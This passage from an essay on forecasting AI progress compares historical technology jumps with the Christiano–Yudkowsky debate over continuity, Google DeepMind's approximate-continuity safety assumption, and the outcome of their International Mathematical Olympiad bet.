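Like Grace, Korzekwa found that progress often speeds up after a major advance. Within ten years of the first atomic bombs, the United States had 15-kiloton artillery shells and hydrogen bombs about a thousand times as powerful as the first bombs. But this pattern also has exceptions, such as Moore's law.

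Another possible warning sign is rapid progress, which often comes before a major advance. Explosive flashes developed during the Manhattan Project produced more intense light than earlier artificial sources, some 15 to 20 years before lasers did. Chemical explosives also improved notably a few years before the atomic bomb. Korzekwa suggests that this pattern may simply reflect the acceleration of technology as a whole from about 1700 to 1950, which would mean that almost any invention from that period followed a burst of progress. If so, a burst is a poor signal, and to use it a forecaster would need to know how many bursts were not followed by a major advance.

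Critics objected that the cases came largely from AI Impacts' collection of jumps and left out technologies such as mobile phones, which developed without a clear jump. Korzekwa agreed that this was basically right, although a few of the cases, including penicillin, were not large jumps. AI may also have no identifiable "first version", in which case a pattern about first versions would be of little use to a forecaster.

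### Christiano's argument from work and reward

In the autumn of 2021, Christiano, Ngo and colleagues debated what such histories imply for artificial general intelligence. Christiano argued that it generally takes a lot of work to turn an idea into something valuable, and that more people are already doing that work when the reward is larger. He therefore expected small ideas with large effects to be rare in big industries. He also expected many groups to have built weaker versions of a technology by the time it becomes important.

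The Wright brothers, two bicycle makers, could lead the world in aviation because the first aircraft were worth almost nothing, so few people competed to build one. Aircraft became valuable only after an industry had spent years improving them, and by then two people could not have pulled far ahead. Christiano expects AI progress to become smoother for the same reason as the field grows.

The atomic bomb fits the first part of this argument but not its conclusion. It took an enormous amount of work, and the reward attracted a large workforce, but no weaker atomic bomb came first. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI. He accepts that inventions often take much work, but says Christiano also needs to assume that several groups will spend something like $10 billion before anyone spends $100 billion, and that the smaller sum will already buy much of the benefit, which it won't if there is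 a large threshold between the two. Yudkowsky also thinks that core research teams often gain little from growing beyond about 50 people.

For AI, these extra assumptions have held up fairly well so far. Companies now spend billions, each generation of models has been useful enough to help pay for the next, and several companies have stayed close in capability. That supports Christiano's account of the years since 2021, but it cannot rule out a threshold at a higher level of capability.

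### Does physics set a prototype's power?

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, disputes the idea that new things must start out weak. He asks what physical mechanism could enforce such a rule, since the laws of nature don't depend on what people find important. The power of a first aeroplane or a first nuclear bomb depends on how flight or nuclear reactions work. Bensinger imagines an alien telling someone in 1800 that new physics will one day make it possible to destroy a city with a single bomb. He argues that even rough physics would be more useful than the history of buildings and boats for estimating how much more destructive than that the bomb might be.

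By the late 1930s, physicists could do much better than rough guesses. Measurements of atomic masses show that about 0.09% of uranium's mass disappears in fission. Einstein's formula converts this into energy:

*E* = *mc*² = 0.0009 × (3 × 10⁸)² ≈ 8 × 10¹³ joules for each kilogram of uranium.

That is the energy of about 19,000 tons of TNT. Nobody could have predicted that much energy by extrapolating the trend in chemical explosives. The calculation gives only the size of the effect, though, not when it would happen, and before 1938 nobody knew of a reaction that would release the energy. AI has no equivalent formula. Bensinger starts from the human mind, which shows that general intelligence can have an enormous effect, but not how much the first artificial version would have.

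Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, defends starting from base rates. If one in twenty earlier technologies had an immediate, very large impact, Shah would give the next one about a 5% chance of doing the same, then adjust that estimate as he learned more details. He compares this to judging a claim that a stranger called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Most people don't have one, so the claim is initially doubtful, but learning that Alice runs a haunted house every Halloween would raise the odds considerably. Shah agrees that "totally new physics" is a detail of that kind. He sees nothing comparable in AI, which he expects to reach human level by scaling up and improving existing methods.

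Bensinger replies that the general rate becomes irrelevant once one knows enough about the particular case. Most shops do not sell books, for example, but that does not matter to someone already standing in a bookshop. This is true, but the two sides disagree about whether they know enough about AI to disregard the general rate. Nate Soares, who also took part in the discussion, explained the difference by comparing AI to flight. In his account, Christiano thinks the equivalent of the Wright brothers' aircraft was AlexNet, a neural network that recognised images in 2012, and that the rest is a long process of improvement. Yudkowsky thinks important ideas are still missing and that progress could be very fast once someone finds them.

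The most capable AI systems of 2026 are successors to the language models of 2021. This supports Christiano and Shah on this point, but less strongly than it may seem, because Yudkowsky could say that the missing ideas have still not been found.

The investor and grant-maker Holden Karnofsky raised a practical problem with relying on physics alone. Many start-ups have a plausible story about how they will transform an industry, and outsiders usually cannot prove that physics forbids it. Someone who gave each of them more than a 5% chance would lose a lot of bets. Base rates help a forecaster avoid this mistake, provided they measure the event being forecast. Sempere pointed out that 24% of the technologies in his survey had a big jump. Shah replied that this counts a jump at any time in a field's history, whereas Yudkowsky predicts one at a particular point, around human-level ability. If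 a field had a 24% chance of one jump in a hundred years, and the jump was equally likely to come at any time, the chance of a jump in a given five-year period would be 1.2%.

### Google DeepMind's assumption of continuity

Shah later led the 2025 paper that quotes Rutherford and sets out Google DeepMind's approach to AI safety. The approach relies on approximate continuity, the paper's term for the idea that general AI capabilities should improve fairly smoothly as computing power, data and research effort increase. If that is right, developers can test their safety methods on each generation of models before much more capable ones are built.

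The assumption is that capabilities improve smoothly with research effort, not necessarily with time. If AI systems begin to do most AI research, effort could rise so fast that capabilities appear to leap from one month to the next, but the same progress could still look smooth when plotted against effort. Shah and colleagues also allow for small surprises, as long as these are rare, do not take a model from complete failure to reliable success, and do not affect many abilities at once.

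The main argument is that a breakthrough in one subproblem of a large field causes only a small change overall, because some subproblems are complements, which means that progress on one is worth little without progress on the others. If a job has ten stages that each take an hour, and someone makes one stage a thousand times faster, the whole job still takes just over nine hours.

Other subproblems are substitutes, so that progress on any of them will do. Total progress is then a sum of many contributions, and lucky and unlucky results partly cancel out. If there are *N* equal contributions with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variation in the total, relative to its size, is smaller than that of a single contribution by a factor of

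√((1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*).

With 100 independent contributions, this is one-tenth. With a correlation of 0.25, it is about a half, and adding more contributions barely lowers it. Shah and colleagues assume only that contributions are partly independent, so the amount of smoothing to expect depends on the correlation, which nobody has measured. A new idea that improves many projects at once would raise it.

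Complements can produce jumps as well as prevent them. If engineers have already made nine stages of the ten-stage job a hundred times faster, the job takes about 65 minutes, nearly all of it spent on the last stage. Speeding up that stage by the same factor cuts the time to six minutes. Aircraft range had this kind of effect on the Atlantic record. Shah and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that in a well-funded field, many people will be working on the slowest stage and will improve it a little at a time. That answer is convincing for a stage that allows partial improvement, but less so for something like a critical mass.

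The paper cites the low rate of large jumps found by AI Impacts and studies of how well researchers can predict test scores. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the model's computing power. In another, they extrapolated broad test scores across a tenfold increase in computing power and were off by up to 20 points, which could be the difference between failing most of a test and passing most of it.

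Large jumps on single tasks seem to be rare. Shah and colleagues searched for cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step, and found only a few. These included jumps on a set of mathematical word problems and on a test designed to trip up language models, each with about a tenfold increase in computing power. But they warn that users sometimes find ways to get better results from a model already on the market, which could produce a sudden gain without new training.

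They find the threshold argument the most persuasive of the opposing arguments, but answer that other technologies have thresholds too, and large jumps are still rare. This is a reasonable prior, but it repeats Shah's 2021 argument, and anyone who thinks AI is unlike those technologies will have the same reply as before.

### The Olympiad test

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction that would separate their views before very capable AI arrived. This was difficult because both expect most years to bring ordinary progress. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest in which school pupils attempt six very hard problems. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records the forecasts. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance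 that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point short of gold. They needed two to three days, and experts had to translate the problems into a formal language. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that a year later a version of Gemini solved five problems in ordinary language within the contest's limit of 4.5 hours a day. The official graders gave it 35 points. An experimental OpenAI model also scored 35. Marcus notes in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that 35 was the cut-off for gold. Christiano accepted that Yudkowsky had won.

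Christiano had worked out the scoring in advance. An observer who initially trusted both forecasters equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal, because Yudkowsky's 16% is twice Christiano's 8%. Without a gold medal, the observer should have shifted towards Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. The result is therefore one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor. It would have been stronger evidence if he had given a higher probability, but he too thought a gold medal unlikely.

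The result is also mostly evidence about mathematics. Christiano pointed out beforehand that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had worked on automated proofs, so his claim about smooth progress in crowded fields did not apply. But he also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capability, from 30% to 50%. By Bayes' rule, this means he thought a gold medal was about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming (13%) than if it was not (6%). So the result counted against his general view, but not against its central argument.

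Christiano later explained his error in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, posted before the 2025 contest, saying that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. Others had underestimated progress by more. The OpenAI researcher who announced the company's result had predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and had thought other forecasters too optimistic (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reproduces the announcement).

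Luck also played a part. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The contest usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, but in 2025 five of the six were rated 25 or below and the last was rated 50. The AI systems solved the first five and failed on the sixth. With a harder set of problems, equally capable systems might have missed the medal. Gemini had already solved a problem rated 30 in May. Epoch AI concludes that the main advance was in reliability, since the models had one chance to submit each proof and made no logical errors in five. The failure on the sixth problem was also consistent with Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem.

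Progress would have looked less sudden to a forecaster who followed scores than to one who followed only whether AI had won gold. The best AI score rose from 28 in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and a perfect 42 in 2026, when models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu solved all six problems, as The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports. Each year's gain was seven points, or one more problem, though this regularity is partly a coincidence because the problems vary in difficulty.

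However, scores cannot exceed 42, so the contest can no longer measure progress. It also never closely resembled research. After the gold medals, the mathematician Daniel Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of 90 minutes on a problem, while high-quality research takes months or years (quoted in Willison, 2025).
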